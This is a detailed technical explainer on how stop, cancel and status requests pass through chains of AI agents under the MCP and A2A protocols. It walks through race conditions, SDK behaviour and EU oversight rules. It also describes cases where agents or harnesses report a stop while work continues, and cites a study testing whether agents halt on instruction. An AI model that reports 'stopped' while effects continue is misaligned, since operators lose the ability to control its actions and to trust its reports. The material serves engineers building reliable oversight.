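# Cancelling, Tracking and Redirecting Work Across Chained AI Agents

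## What a stop has to do when agents hire other agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools to do things like search the web, run code, send e-mail or pay a bill. An agent that lacks some skill or access can hand part of its job to an agent run by another company, which may in turn hand part of it to a third. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu et al., 2026) dates the industry's push towards this kind of collaboration to 2024 and after. Programmers have had to cancel and track work on distant machines for decades, but chained agents make this harder because no single program runs the whole chain and a language model picks the next step at each link.

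### A trip that passes through three companies

Suppose a person asks company A's assistant to arrange four days in Lisbon for a conference. The assistant passes the request to a software travel agent at company B, which buys the flights and passes the hotel to a software booking agent at company C. The booking agent picks a room and charges the person's card 480 euros through a payment tool. The A2A project introduces its protocol with a similar example, in which a user asks an assistant to plan an international trip and separate agents handle flights, hotels, tours and currency.

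Inside each of these agents, the language model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, repeatedly sends the model its instructions, reads the text that comes back and acts on it. A tool call is a structured request in that text, such as the booking agent's request to charge a card. The harness checks whether the call is allowed, executes it and adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads the result before producing the next step. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that lets a user cancel a whole turn, a single tool call or a background sub-agent, but passes the cancellation on only to tools that support it.

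The harness can therefore stop an agent by ending its loop, whatever the model would have done next. A stop can also arrive as text that the model reads, in which case whether the agent stops depends on how the model responds.

In each link between agents, a client asks for work and a server does it. The travel agent is a server to the assistant and a client of the booking agent. Each link is called a hop, and the trip has three hops: assistant to travel agent, travel agent to booking agent, and booking agent to payment tool.

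### The two protocols

Two open standards carry the messages across these hops. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes an application, or host, that creates one client for each server it connects to, and servers that offer tools, data and prompt templates. A server should receive only the context it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. So the payment tool receives an amount and a card reference but no details of the trip. The current version is named by its date, 28 July 2026. Its announcement reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the project's main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

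According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which connects agents to other agents, in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, and the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation that August. An agent publishes a card that lists its skills and address. When a client sends it a message, the agent either answers directly or opens a task, which has its own identifier and status and lasts beyond the message that started it. The client uses the identifier to track the task until it reaches a final status, such as completed or cancelled.

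According to Ghumare, the client has no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. In the trip, the assistant holds the identifier of a task at company B, but it can't learn that company C is involved unless the travel agent reports it. Even knowing that would not be enough to stop company C's work, because under the A2A specification a server must restrict each client to the tasks it has authority to see, and a cancel request for any other task returns an error. The person's stop therefore has to pass from company to company, and software at each one has to turn a stop on its own task into cancel requests for any tasks it has delegated.

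MCP and A2A overlap more in practice than the A2A project's advice of "MCP for tools and A2A for agents" suggests. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, note that a developer can offer a simple A2A skill as an MCP tool. Predoaia and colleagues built the same multi-agent system twice, once over each protocol. In it, one agent directs a second that drafts a formal model of some subject, while two more check the draft's syntax and meaning and send it back for repair. Both versions worked. The MCP version was lighter, but the developers had to write the conversation and task tracking themselves. A2A supplied that tracking but added considerable complexity. The comparison covers one narrow scenario, and the paper presents its results as design observations.

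Because MCP and A2A overlap, Company C could offer its booking agent as an MCP tool that takes dates and a budget. The travel agent would then make what looks like one tool call, though another model might take dozens of steps to complete it. Cancelling at that hop would follow MCP's rules instead of A2A's.

### Four things that "stopped" can mean

The conference falls through, and the person tells the assistant to stop. The assistant replies "Stopped." That reply could be true in any of four senses:

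1. Received. The order has arrived, and the receiver has confirmed it. Such a reply is an acknowledgement.
2. Ceased. The agent takes no more steps: its harness sends the model no new request and starts no new tool call.
3. No further outside effect. An outside effect is a change in the world that the agent cannot withdraw by itself, such as a payment or a sent e-mail. After the stop, none occurs.
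4. Undone. Somebody has reversed what the agents did before the stop: the airline has refunded the flights and the hotel has released the room.

An agent can receive a stop and carry on, as when the booking agent acknowledges the stop but books the room anyway. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested acknowledging and stopping separately. Each agent had to check a server's health by running a few harmless commands, and a halt reached it after its first or second command. The experiment recorded whether the agent ran no further commands and whether its final message mentioned the halt, so an agent could pass one test and fail the other. Agent protocols also allow work to continue after a cancel request. An A2A server will attempt to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed", and the receiver of an MCP cancel request may ignore it, as *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing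 damage in multi-agent systems, notes in its comparison of existing controls.

An agent can also stop while one of its actions is still taking effect. Say the booking agent's harness sent the charge two seconds before the stop came in. The harness ends the loop and the model takes no further step, but the card is still charged 480 euros a moment later. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) found similar behavior in a test that interrupted a 30-second command. The harness reported "aborted before completion" at once, but in all three runs the command ran to its end and left its side effect behind. Three runs in one mode of one harness is a tiny sample, but it is enough to show that a harness can report a command as aborted when the command goes on to finish.

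*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of how agent frameworks handle approvals, cancellations and timeouts, counts an effect as having happened at the commit point, after which the tool cannot revoke the action on its own. An e-mail reaches that point when the mail system accepts it, and a payment when the request captures it. Computation before that point does not count as an effect. Khan says a cancellation implies to the operator who orders it that no further effect of the run will occur once the caller has seen the stop confirmed. In widely used frameworks, however, effects do occur after that confirmation.

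The items on the list don't have to happen in order, since effects can end while work goes on. If company C put a check (a fence) just before the payment to refuse any charge for a stopped booking, its agent could go on comparing hotels for an hour and waste only computing time.

Finally, even a perfect stop doesn't undo what the agents have already done. The flights the travel agent bought twenty minutes ago stay bought. Khan leaves rollback outside the contract because it concerns what happens outside the window of the stop. *Airlock* lists no rollback in either MCP or A2A. Some agent frameworks offer recovery by restoring a saved state of the program and running the later steps again. This rewinds the agent's own records but not the bank's, and Khan found that an effect from before the resume point can execute a second time. Reversing a payment takes a new action, a refund, which a running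 program or a person has to request. If every agent in the chain has stopped, none is left to request it, so whoever designs the stop has to decide which agents keep running to clean up and what they may still do.

With several companies in the chain, each of these senses can be true at one and false at the next. Ten seconds after the person's order, the trip might stand like this:

| | Received | Ceased | No further outside effect | Undone |
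|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant (company A) | yes | yes | yes | nothing to undo |
| Travel agent (company B) | yes | yes | yes | no, the flights stand |
| Booking agent (company C) | no, company B sent no cancel request | no, it is still comparing hotels | no, it will charge the card | no |

The assistant's "Stopped" is true of the assistant, but the hotel search has become an orphan, meaning work that continues after the party that requested it has cancelled, crashed or lost track of it. This problem is manageable within one harness. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* sets out what a stop should guarantee there, and its tests cover the rules that no tool starts afterwards, that open approval requests close, and that helper agents stop and record who stopped them. One program launched all of those and can keep a list of them, but no program has such a list when the work is spread across companies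 A, B and C.

### Stopping, seeing and redirecting

People who interrupt work don't always want to end it. Someone whose agents are booking a conference trip may want to cancel it, or only to see what the agents have bought, what is pending and what backing out would cost. They may also want to redirect the work, for example because the conference has moved to Porto on the same dates.

A person often needs to see the state of the work before deciding whether to stop it. If the hotel is paid for and non-refundable, letting the booking finish may cost less than abandoning it, but a person who cannot see the payment cannot weigh that. Like "stopped", the status "working" can also mislead, because company B can report it whether company C is doing a great deal or nothing.

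Redirecting is the hardest of these operations for a chain of agents. A stop only has to identify the task and order its end, so it is the same at every hop, whereas each agent has to work out what a change means for its own part of the task. If someone says "Move it to Porto, but I'd still like to arrive on Tuesday", the travel agent has to find new flights and the booking agent has to find a room in a new city. Each model rewrites the request before passing it down, so details can get lost on the way. If the travel agent rebooks before the booking agent receives the change, the person ends up with a flight to Porto and a room in Lisbon. They could avoid this by stopping everything and starting again, but then they would pay for whatever can't be undone.

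A2A has separate operations for cancelling, tracking and redirecting work. A client cancels a task with one request, reads its state with others, and sends new instructions as another message, which the server must refuse once the task has reached a final status. MCP was built around tool calls and fits these needs less well.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt systems it classes as high-risk. Under the 2024 wording, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July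 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation. The rule would probably not cover the Lisbon trip, because travel booking is not among the fields named, but it would cover a chain that screened job applicants. For that chain, acknowledging the stop would plainly not be enough, and it would be hard to call its state safe while a payment or a rejection letter was still on its way out. However, the clause does not define "safe state", and it refers to a single system, so it is unclear whether agents from three companies count as one system or three.

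## Cancelling a call or a task in MCP

Suppose the last hop of the Lisbon trip, from the booking agent to the payment tool, uses MCP. The booking agent's harness is then the client and the payment tool is the server. When the client requests a charge of 480 euros, the server can handle it as an ordinary call, where the client waits for the result, or as a task, where the server returns a task ID straight away and works in the background while the client checks back. MCP has a separate way to cancel each, and a client must not use the message that cancels a call to cancel a task.

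In MCP's specification, implementers have to follow a "must" rule, can depart from a "should" rule for a good reason, and can choose whether to follow a "may" rule. Most of the rules about actually stopping work are "should" rules.

### Cancelling a call

MCP messages use the JSON-RPC format. Each request has an ID, and the response includes the same ID so the client can match them. A notification has no ID and gets no response.

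The messages travel over either stdio or HTTP. Over stdio, the client starts the server as a program on the same machine, and all their messages share one channel. Over HTTP, the server runs independently, often on another company's machines, and the client sends each request as a separate web request. The server can answer with a single result, or open a stream and send progress reports before the result.

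Over stdio, the client cancels by sending a notification with the ID of the request it no longer wants:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/cancelled",
  "params": {
    "requestId": "charge-17",
    "reason": "Conference called off"
  }
}
```

The reason is optional, and its only use is in logs and displays.

Over HTTP, a client using the 2026-07-28 revision cancels a request by closing the stream on which it was waiting, instead of sending a cancellation message. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, the server must treat the closed stream as a cancellation, should stop the work as soon as practical and must send nothing more about that request. Each request has its own stream, so the server can tell which one was cancelled. But the client can't give a reason by closing a stream, and the server can't tell whether a person cancelled the request or the connection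 dropped.

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* states that a server that receives a cancel notification should stop processing the request, free the resources it was using and send no response. The server may ignore the notification if it doesn't recognise the ID, if the work has already finished, or if "the request cannot be cancelled". That last exception is broad, because the server's developer decides which requests it covers and doesn't have to tell the client. The developer of a payment tool could reasonably apply it to every charge.

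The client can't tell whether the server stopped at once or ignored the notification and is still working, because the server sends nothing back in either case. The harness can truthfully tell the person only that it asked for a cancellation. This fits the specification's advice that application developers show when somebody has *requested* a cancellation.

### Timeouts

A client should set a time limit on every request so that a hung server doesn't hold a connection open forever. When the limit passes, the client should cancel the request and stop waiting. It may restart the timer each time the server reports progress, but it should also enforce a maximum that no progress report can extend.

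Say the booking agent cancels a request after 30 seconds of silence or five minutes in total. A payment tool that reports "still processing" every ten seconds keeps the request open for five minutes, and then the client cancels it. Without the five-minute limit, a faulty server could tie up a client indefinitely by reporting progress it wasn't making.

Servers therefore receive many cancellations that no person requested. Over HTTP, some of the machines that relay traffic between client and server add more by closing idle connections. The specification encourages servers to prevent this by occasionally sending an empty comment line on long-lived streams.

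A broken connection is a particular problem for payments. According to the *Key Changes* for the 2026-07-28 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a client whose stream breaks loses that request and must resend it under a new ID. If the bank took the 480 euros just before the connection failed, the second request looks like a new purchase, and the bank will charge the card twice unless the payment tool has some other way to recognise the order.

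### Cancelling a task

A hotel search that takes twenty minutes shouldn't depend on a connection that lasts twenty minutes. Chang and McCaffrey (2026), in *Tasks Extension*, define an optional addition to MCP for such work. The client declares in each request that it can handle tasks, and the server decides call by call whether to open one. If it does, it replies with a task ID, but only once it has recorded the task firmly enough that a status query would find it. The client then sends `tasks/get` at intervals to read the status, of which there are five:

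| Status | Meaning | Terminal? |
|---|---|---|
| `working` | The server is processing the request | no |
| `input_required` | The server needs an answer from the client before it can go on | no |
| `completed` | The call returned its result | yes |
| `failed` | A protocol error ended the call | yes |
| `cancelled` | The call ended by cancellation before it completed | yes |

A task can't leave a terminal status. The `completed` status doesn't always mean success, because a call that returns an ordinary error message has still returned a result. If the booking tool finds no free rooms, its task can still end as `completed`, so the client has to read the result before reporting that the hotel is booked.

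To cancel a task, the client sends a request with the task's ID. A real ID would be much longer than this one, since servers must make task IDs hard to guess:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tasks/cancel",
  "params": { "taskId": "hotel-4f9c" }
}
```

The full message also carries the protocol version and the client's declaration that it supports tasks. Over HTTP the client copies the task ID into a header, so that the server's network can route the request to the machine that holds the task. The server then replies:

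```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "result": { "resultType": "complete" }
}
```

The word "complete" marks this as an ordinary finished reply, as opposed to one that opens a new task. It doesn't indicate whether the hotel search has ended, so a harness that pasted the reply into a model's conversation could lead the model to report a completed cancellation.

The server must acknowledge the cancel request but doesn't have to stop the work. After the acknowledgement, the status may stay at `working` with no deadline for it to change, and it may end as `completed` if the work finished first. Chang and McCaffrey state that "eventual transition to `cancelled` is not guaranteed". The client may delete everything it holds about the task as soon as it has sent the request, without checking the status again.

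The stated reason for the empty reply is that in many systems the program that receives the cancel request isn't the one doing the work. A separate worker picks up the request later and decides when to act on it, so a status sent back immediately would usually just repeat what the next `tasks/get` would show. That is a good argument for keeping the reply empty, but it does little to justify the permission to delete records. The client can lose track of an unwanted report without harm, but losing track of a payment can cost the person 480 euros.

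Chang and McCaffrey's text, whose status is "final", has almost the same wording on cancellation as the version on the extension's own website, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*. The website requires servers to acknowledge only requests that succeed, while the final text has no such limit, though both specify that servers return an error for an unknown task ID. More importantly, the final text requires the server to check, on every request about a task, that the client has permission to access it. The website has no such rule and lets a server treat the task ID as proof of access, so anybody who obtained the ID could cancel the task.

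### A payment that finishes while the cancel request is in transit

Suppose the payment tool opens a task for the hotel charge, and the person's stop arrives two seconds later:

1. At 0.0 seconds, the booking agent requests the charge and receives a task ID.
2. At 2.0 seconds, the stop reaches the booking agent, and its harness sends `tasks/cancel`.
3. At 2.1 seconds, the bank takes the 480 euros. The cancel request is still on its way.
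4. At 2.2 seconds, the cancel request arrives, and the payment tool acknowledges it.
5. At 2.3 seconds, the payment tool records the task as `completed` and stores the receipt.

Neither side has broken a rule. If the booking agent's harness keeps checking the status, it will find `completed` with the receipt, and it can then report the charge and request a refund. A single check may not be enough, because the status at 2.25 seconds would still have been `working`. If the harness deleted the task ID at 2.0 seconds, as it is allowed to, it can't check, and the person hears "Stopped" while the charge goes through.

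This race is worse for an ordinary call. Over HTTP, the server must not send anything after the client closes the stream, so the client never gets the receipt. Over stdio, the receipt might still arrive, because the response and the cancel notification can cross in transit, but the client should ignore responses to cancelled requests. Ignoring them makes sense for a weather lookup, but for a payment, a developer has good reason to depart from that recommendation and keep the late response.

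### What the official development kits do with a cancel

Most developers use a development kit, a library that sends and answers MCP's messages for them, so in practice much of what a cancel does depends on the kit.

*Tasks*, the Model Context Protocol's guide to tasks in its official C# SDK, describes a server that handles `tasks/cancel` in two steps. The server first marks the task as `cancelled`, unless the task has already reached a terminal status. It then sends a signal that the tool's code can check. Cancellation is cooperative, so a tool that never checks the signal runs to the end.

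In the payment example, the order of those steps leaves the task with a misleading status. The kit requires the task store, the component that records each task's status, to leave a terminal status unchanged so that a late cancellation can't overwrite a finished result. The same rule stops a late result from overwriting a cancellation. At 2.2 seconds the kit marks the charge as `cancelled`, which is defensible because the call hasn't yet returned. At 2.3 seconds the store ignores the payment tool's attempt to record the charge as completed, so a client that checks the status afterwards reads `cancelled` for a charge that went through. A payment tool built this way needs to keep its own record of charges, and its clients should check that record before reporting that no money moved.

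*Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) walks through a cancellation on a demonstration server. The client starts a simulated report, sends `tasks/cancel`, receives the empty reply and asks for the status, which comes back as `cancelled` about ten seconds after the task began. The walkthrough is a useful check that the messages work as described, but the status alone doesn't establish that the code writing the report stopped.

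The C# kit can also send a cancel request automatically. If its automatic polling finds a task at `input_required` for 60 checks in a row with no new request for input, it stops polling, sends `tasks/cancel` without waiting to see whether it works, and reports an error to the application. At one check per second, this takes about a minute, so a task could be cancelled because the server was slow to send its next request for input. Developers can raise the limit.

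According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, an application using the official TypeScript kit aborts a call the same way on every connection. When a call is aborted or a request times out, the kit closes the stream on a 2026 HTTP connection and sends `notifications/cancelled` over stdio or to an older server. The kit does not send `tasks/` requests to servers on the 2026 revision and raises an error locally instead, so an application needs other code to cancel a task on such a server.

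### What changed from the earlier revisions

The previous revision, dated 25 November 2025, handled most of this differently:

| | 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can cancel a request | either side | the client |
| The connection drops during a call | the call goes on | the server treats it as a cancellation |
| Reply to `tasks/cancel` | the task, marked `cancelled` | an empty acknowledgement |
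| Cancelling a finished task | an error | an empty acknowledgement |
| Status if the work finishes after the cancel | `cancelled` | may be `completed` |

Before the new revision, either side could cancel because either side could make requests. For instance, a server could ask the client to put a question to the user and then withdraw the question. Servers on the new revision don't send requests. When a server needs something during an ordinary call, it returns a result that lists what it needs, and the client repeats the call with the answers. A server now sends `notifications/cancelled` only to tell a client that it is closing a stream of update notices the client had subscribed to.

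The rule on dropped connections has reversed. Under Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025), a disconnection "SHOULD NOT be interpreted as the client cancelling its request", and a client that wanted to cancel had to send an explicit notification. This suited a design in which a connection could close before the request finished. If the server supported it, a client that lost its stream could reconnect, name the last message it had received and resume from there. A server could also close the connection deliberately, to avoid holding it open, and leave the client to reconnect later.

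The 2026 revision removed sessions, and with them the ability to resume a stream, to make servers easier to run at scale. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement of the release candidate, a remote server used to need a shared store of sessions and a way to send each client back to the same machine, whereas now any machine can take any request. Because a client can't resume a stream, a server that keeps working after a disconnection can't deliver its result. The new rule makes it easier to stop work, since a client that crashes now cancels its open calls, but clients with unreliable connections can lose half-finished work.

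Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025), a client could get a definite but wrong status for a task. The server had to mark the task as `cancelled` before replying to the cancellation request, and the task had to stay `cancelled` even if the work ran to completion. In the payment example, a client checking the status would keep seeing `cancelled`, as it can with the C# kit today. The page also warned clients to fetch anything they needed before cancelling, because the server could delete a cancelled task immediately.

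The 2026 rules remove that false assurance, but they also remove a useful signal. Under the 2025 rules, if the payment tool had recorded the charge as completed before the cancel request arrived, it had to reject the request with an error, so the client knew it was too late. The 2026 extension lists no such error. The client gets the same empty acknowledgement whether or not its request arrived in time, and it has to ask for the status to find out.

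### When the two ends follow different revisions

Normally the client and server agree on a protocol version and both follow it. Under the 2025 rules, the client proposed a version in its first message, the server answered with one it supported, and the client disconnected if it couldn't use that version. Under the 2026 rules, each request names its version, and a server that doesn't support it returns an error listing the versions it does support. Problems arise when software declares one version but follows another. A half-finished upgrade can cause this, as can a relay that uses the old version with its clients and the new one with its servers.

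The most dangerous combination is a client that follows the new cancellation rules and a server that follows the old ones. The client cancels by closing the stream, but under the old rules the server should not treat a disconnection as a cancellation, so it carries on and charges the card. Neither end reports an error, because each has done what its own revision recommends.

The reverse combination, a client written for the 2025 revision and a server on the new one, loses work. If the client's connection drops for a second, the client tries to resume, but the server has already cancelled the request. A server that supports only the new revision should answer the attempt to reconnect with an error, so the client can at least detect the failure. The older client may also try to cancel by sending `notifications/cancelled` over HTTP while it leaves the stream open. The new revision gives that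 message no role over HTTP, so a server could reject it, or accept it and do nothing.

The official kits reduce these risks by being conservative. A client built with the second version of the TypeScript kit uses the older protocol unless its developer opts in to the new one, and the kit handles every revision from October 2024 to November 2025 as a single family. Many connections will therefore probably keep following the 2025 rules well after both companies have updated their software, and a developer can't tell from the installation date how a closed stream will be interpreted.

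The two designs for tasks don't work together. The C# kit has no bridge between them, so when one end uses its old version of tasks and the other its new one, the client receives an ordinary result instead of a task. The client can still cancel the call, but it has no task ID, and the work again depends on the connection. A server built on the new version also rejects status requests in the old format. Anyone upgrading a server to the new version should first let its tasks finish or cancel them, since clients may have no way to reach them afterwards.

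Even when the client and server both use the 2026 revision, the server must return an error if a `tasks/cancel` request doesn't repeat the client's declaration that it supports tasks. Chang and McCaffrey give the error code as -32003, but the released revision changed it to -32021. A client that checks for the old code won't identify the reason for the rejection.

### When the client has lost the task ID

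The 2025 revision had a `tasks/list` request that returned the tasks a client could access. The 2026 extension removed it, so a client that crashes before it saves a task ID, or deletes the ID too early, can no longer get a list of its running tasks from the server.

Chang and McCaffrey removed the request to list tasks because many servers can't reliably tell which tasks belong to which client. Some MCP servers don't ask clients to identify themselves at all, so a list would show one client's tasks to another. Tying the list to a session would have solved this, but the new revision has no sessions. The 2025 rules already advised servers that couldn't identify their clients not to offer a list, so the removal affects only clients of servers that could identify them.

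Losing a task ID is serious for those clients because `tasks/cancel` requires one. If the booking agent's harness crashes and restarts without its task IDs, it can't cancel the hotel search, which is now orphaned. If a person then says "stop everything", the harness will stop only the work it has a record of. Each task has a lifetime, after which the server may mark it as failed and delete its record, but the server doesn't have to stop the work. Deleting the record can make an orphaned task harder to find while it is still running.

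Clients should therefore save task IDs somewhere that survives a crash, as the extension recommends. The extension lets clients delete the IDs after a cancel request, but they should keep the ID of any task with an outside effect at least until the task reaches a terminal status. A client may still never receive an ID, because the server records the task before sending its ID and the connection can break in between. Developers could disagree about whether the server should then drop the task, since a disconnection cancels a request but the extension makes `tasks/cancel` the way to cancel a task. The client must send its request again, which may create a second task alongside the first.

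A company can close this gap on its own servers. The payment tool's server could offer an ordinary tool, behind a login, that lists a customer's open charges, and the booking agent could call it after a restart. MCP doesn't define such a tool, so every client would need code for each company's version.

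## Cancelling a task in A2A

In the Lisbon trip, the hops between companies use A2A. The assistant opens a task at the travel agent, which opens another at the booking agent. To cancel either task, the client sends a `CancelTask` request with the task's ID. The response contains the task and its current state, whereas MCP returns only an empty acknowledgement. However, that state is only as reliable as the code each agent's developer writes to produce it. The rules below come from version 1.0 of the A2A specification.

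### The states of a task

If an agent answers a message directly, the client has nothing to cancel. If it opens a task, the specification defines eight states for that task, plus a placeholder for an unknown one. Their full names begin with `TASK_STATE_`:

| State | Meaning | Type | Can a client cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | The agent has acknowledged the task | in progress | yes |
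| `WORKING` | The agent is processing the task | in progress | yes |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | The agent needs more information | interrupted | yes |
| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | The agent needs a credential or somebody's approval | interrupted | yes |
| `COMPLETED` | The task finished successfully | terminal | no |
| `FAILED` | The task ended with an error | terminal | no |
| `CANCELED` | The task ended by cancellation before completion | terminal | no |
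| `REJECTED` | The agent decided not to do the task, at the start or later | terminal | no |

A "yes" in the last column means only that the client can try to cancel the task. The specification lists no states in which a cancel must succeed, and an agent may refuse while the task is still running because "cancellation might not be supported at its current stage". For example, a booking agent could reasonably refuse while the bank is processing a charge.

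A task in the interrupted state `AUTH_REQUIRED` can resume without the client doing anything. Suppose the booking agent needs the cardholder to approve the 480 euros on the bank's website. The approval goes straight to the booking agent, which may then continue immediately. If the person no longer wants the hotel but a colleague who shares the card approves the charge, the booking can still go ahead. To stop the task safely, the client should therefore cancel it rather than leave the request unanswered.

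A client can't cancel a task until it has the task ID, which by default may arrive too late. `SendMessage`, the request that starts the work, normally waits until the task reaches a terminal or interrupted state before it returns. If the booking agent works for ten minutes without asking anything, the travel agent gets the ID only after the task has ended. A client can avoid this by setting `returnImmediately` to true, or by using the streaming version of the request, which sends the task first. Another passage in the specification requires `SendMessage` to return immediately in every case, so developers could easily disagree about the default. A client that may need to stop the work should set `returnImmediately` explicitly.

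### What happens to a cancel request

If the two companies use JSON-RPC, one of the three message formats that A2A supports, the travel agent's request looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "method": "CancelTask",
  "params": { "id": "booking-7c21" }
}
```

The outer `id` belongs to the request and the inner one to the task. The client can attach metadata, such as a reason for cancelling, but A2A defines no field for a reason, so the companies would have to agree on one. A typical server would then handle the request in four steps:

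1. It checks the client's identity, as it must for every request.
2. It looks up the task. If the task doesn't exist, or the client has no right to see it, the server returns `TaskNotFoundError`. Using one error for both cases prevents a client from finding out about other clients' tasks.
3. It checks whether the task can still be cancelled, and returns `TaskNotCancelableError` if it can't.
4. It attempts to cancel the task and returns the updated task.

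If the attempt succeeds at once, the reply looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "result": {
    "id": "booking-7c21",
    "contextId": "trip-58",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_CANCELED" }
  }
}
```

The reply to a cancel request may show a state other than `CANCELED`, since the specification doesn't guarantee that cancellation will succeed. A2A also has no state for a task that is still stopping. If the booking agent needs twenty seconds to wind down, its reply may still show `WORKING`, the same state an agent that had ignored the request would report. The travel agent then has to check again with `GetTask`, and the specification sets no deadline for the state to change.

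When a cancel request arrives after the work has finished, A2A gives the client more information than MCP does. Suppose the booking agent finishes the booking at 2.1 seconds and the cancel request arrives at 2.2. The booking agent returns `TaskNotCancelableError`, so the travel agent knows the cancel had no effect. The error doesn't identify the state, but a `GetTask` request will return `COMPLETED` and the booking, and the travel agent can then ask for a refund. Client code should also handle a late cancel that returns no error, because Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* documents a command that returns the finished state unchanged.

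A cancel is harder to handle when it arrives after the payment but before the end of the task. Suppose the bank takes the money at 2.1 seconds, the cancel arrives at 2.2, and the booking agent would have written the confirmation at 2.5. The agent can correctly mark the task as `CANCELED` because the task had not completed, even though the hotel has been paid. The developer can prevent confusion by attaching the receipt to the cancelled task as an artifact, A2A's term for an output of a task. A status message would be a poor place for the receipt, because a client that reconnects may miss status messages, and the specification warns against relying on them for critical information.

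The specification's passages on repeated cancels seem to conflict. One says cancelling is idempotent, meaning that repeating the request has the same effect as sending it once, but that a repeat may return `TaskNotFoundError` if the server has already deleted the task. Another says that cancelling an already cancelled task produces `TaskNotCancelableError`. The passages are compatible if "effect" refers to the task and not to the reply, but then a repeated request can return an error even though the first one worked.

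If the travel agent's first cancel succeeds but the connection drops before the reply arrives, its harness will probably try again and receive `TaskNotCancelableError`. If the harness passes this error straight to the model, the model could tell the person that the hotel can't be cancelled. The harness should instead fetch the task and report its state. If the retry returns `TaskNotFoundError`, the harness can't fetch the task or be sure how it ended.

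### The code that ends the work

A2A treats each agent as a closed box, so the protocol can define the format of a `CancelTask` request but not how the agent stops. *The Agent Executor*, part of the A2A Project's tutorial for the official Python development kit, explains that the kit receives the messages and the developer writes a class with an `execute` method that does the work and a `cancel` method that handles requests to end it. Koog's *A2A server* documents a similar split for a separate agent framework.

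`execute` and `cancel` run separately. While `execute` is waiting for a model or a hotel website, a cancel request can arrive over another connection, and the kit then calls `cancel`. That method has to signal the running `execute` to stop, for example by setting a flag that `execute` checks between steps, and publish the new state so that the client can see it. The TypeScript reference for ADK, Google's kit for building agents, assigns both duties to `cancel`. If `cancel` only publishes the state, the client will see `CANCELED` while the agent keeps working.

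Some published examples do neither. In the Python kit's hello-world sample, `cancel` only raises an error with the text "cancel not supported", as Glama's copy of the code and Tencent Cloud's Chinese translation of the tutorial show. That is reasonable for an agent that replies "Hello World" and finishes, but Agno's *Basic agent* has the same line in an example that uses an OpenAI model, where there could be real work to cancel. Developers often start from samples like these, so an agent could easily reach customers with a `cancel` method that doesn't stop the work.

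An empty `cancel` method is worse than one that raises an error, because the client gets no sign that anything went wrong. The documentation for AG2, another agent framework, includes an example of a custom executor with three dots in place of the code for both `execute` and `cancel`, as a placeholder for the developer to fill in. In Python, three dots are valid code that does nothing, so a developer who fills in `execute` and forgets `cancel` will have an agent that accepts the cancel call, raises no error and carries on working.

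Even when a cancel method works, it may mark the task as cancelled before the agent has stopped. An earlier version of the executor in Strands Agents, an open-source kit, refused every cancel request with A2A's `UnsupportedOperationError`. The current version marks the task as `CANCELED` and signals the agent to stop, but the agent may still finish its current model call. This is usually harmless, since a model call on its own only produces text.

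a2akit, a third-party server kit, carries more risk. It signals the code doing the work and waits 60 seconds by default. If the code hasn't stopped by then, the kit records the task as `CANCELED` anyway. Suppose the booking agent is stuck on a slow hotel website when the cancel arrives, and the site responds after 75 seconds. The client has been reading `CANCELED` for 15 seconds when the agent resumes and charges the card. There is a case for the time limit, because without it a stuck worker could leave the task at `WORKING` forever, but the result is a terminal state that records the kit's patience running out and not the end of the work.

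A client can't tell in advance how an agent will handle a cancel request, because the agent's card has fields for streaming and push notification support but none for cancellation. The specification requires every implementation to support `CancelTask` but doesn't guarantee that a cancellation will succeed, so an agent that refuses every request could arguably still comply.

Anyone who plans to rely on another company's agent should test whether cancelling a task stops the work. They could ask the agent to send ten e-mails to their own address, one a minute, cancel after the third and see whether a fourth arrives. This is a better test than reading the task's state, because the agent's own code sets that state.

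### Stopping everything in a context

A2A groups the tasks and messages of one conversation under a context ID. A2A Project's *Life of a Task* explains that once a task has ended, any follow-up has to begin a new interaction with the same context ID, so a context can collect many tasks. The trip's context at company B might include a completed task for the flights, a running task to change the seats and an interrupted task for the hotel. Cancelling the hotel task doesn't affect the seat change.

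`CancelTask` accepts one task ID. None of A2A's eleven operations cancels everything in a context, everything a client has started or everything on a server. A context has no state either, so a client can't close one to keep new tasks out. An operator, meaning whoever runs the client, has to find the tasks with `ListTasks` and cancel them one at a time:

1. Stop the client from sending new messages to the agent, because any of them could open another task.
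2. Call `ListTasks` with the context ID, or without it to get every task on the server that the client may see.
3. Read all the pages. A page holds 50 tasks by default and 100 at most, and the last page has an empty `nextPageToken`.
4. Send `CancelTask` for every task that isn't in a terminal state.
5. Check each of these tasks with `GetTask` until it reaches a terminal state.
6. List the tasks again and repeat until none is still active.

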